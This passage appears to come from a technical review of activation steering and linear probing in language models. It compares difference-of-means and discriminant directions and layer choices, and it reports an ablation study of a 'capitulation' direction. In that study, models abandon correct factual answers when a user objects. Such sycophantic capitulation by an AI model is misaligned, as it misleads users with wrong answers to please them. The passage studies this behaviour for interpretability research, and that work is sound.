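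Part of this correlation could come from vector length alone. If the vectors kept their original lengths, a longer difference of means would both raise the predictor and steer more strongly at the same nominal strength. But the average cosine similarity between individual pairs and the difference of means doesn't depend on length in this way, and it still correlated at 0.63 to 0.82 within each model.

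Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering performance across their 50 behaviours. But they measured separation as the raw gap between the two sides, without dividing by the variation within each. By that measure, a gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 counts as more separation than a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, even though it separates the groups much less well. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the gap is between activations or between trait ratings.

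They also measured success differently, using the average trait rating of the steered answers rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a trait that the model already shows would look easy to steer. Trait ratings also rose and then fell as steering strength increased, which could hide a relationship if large vectors overshot. The two sets of results therefore don't directly contradict each other. The positive evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and it is still unclear whether these signs predict effects on open-ended answers.

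Llama's role directions steered weakly, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because those directions were stable averages, and the stability of an average is only weak evidence of how well the individual differences agreed.

Even a successful predictor wouldn't prove that the direction is the right one. To see why their predictor works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The predictor tended to be higher when the difference of means matched that direction more closely (rank correlation 0.91). But the other features in these activations were random noise. In real contrast pairs, a nuisance attribute such as a cheerful tone could raise the predictor's value while turning the difference of means away from sycophancy.

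### Reading a trait and changing it

The best direction for detecting a trait is often not the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a series of directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(mean⁺ − mean⁻)

where Σ is the same matrix as in the linear discriminant and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and smaller values come closer to the discriminant. The researchers again chose strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so no direction could win just by pushing harder.

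For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the directions that best detected each concept had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best with directions nearer the difference of means. The best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment.

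The earlier example with text length shows how this can happen. The linear discriminant there, (1, −0.8), was the better detector because of its negative second number. But adding it to an activation also lowers the activation's second number, which the trait never does. It moves the activation only 78% as far along the trait direction as a push of the same length in that direction would.

The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, in one model, detection was most accurate at layer 27 and steering was most effective at layer 20. If steering fails at a layer chosen for its detection AUROC, the only problem may be the choice of layer.

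Shafran and Geva show that detection accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a direction steers. They trained classifiers whose directions were restricted to those the model's output is sensitive to. With this restriction, median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

### Removing a direction

Adding a direction shows what the model does when someone pushes it. To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, a researcher can remove it instead:

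h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v

This sets the activation's score along v to zero. If the model uses v to produce the behaviour, the behaviour should become less common.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tried this on one kind of sycophancy. A model answered a factual question correctly, a user objected, and the researchers recorded whether it switched to a wrong answer. For each model, they compared activations from cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They then removed the resulting direction at every layer and tested new questions:

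| Model | AUROC | Gave in before | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

Only the most accurate of the three directions had a detectable effect. The other two also separated the cases better than shuffled labels did, so beating chance was not enough to show that the model used them. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy predicts its causal relevance better than its statistical significance does.

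Three models with one positive result are too few to establish that rule. The estimates for the two Qwen models differ by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, so the smaller model may have a similar effect that the experiment missed. The models also differ in size and family, as well as in the accuracy of their directions. A stronger test would use a single model and remove several directions of varying accuracy and some random ones.

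Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three quarters of the capitulation remained, so this direction is at most part of the mechanism. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection, because the cases compared for each question always used different kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment. As a further test, Aamir and Bin Adil suggest adding the direction, which should make the model give in more often.
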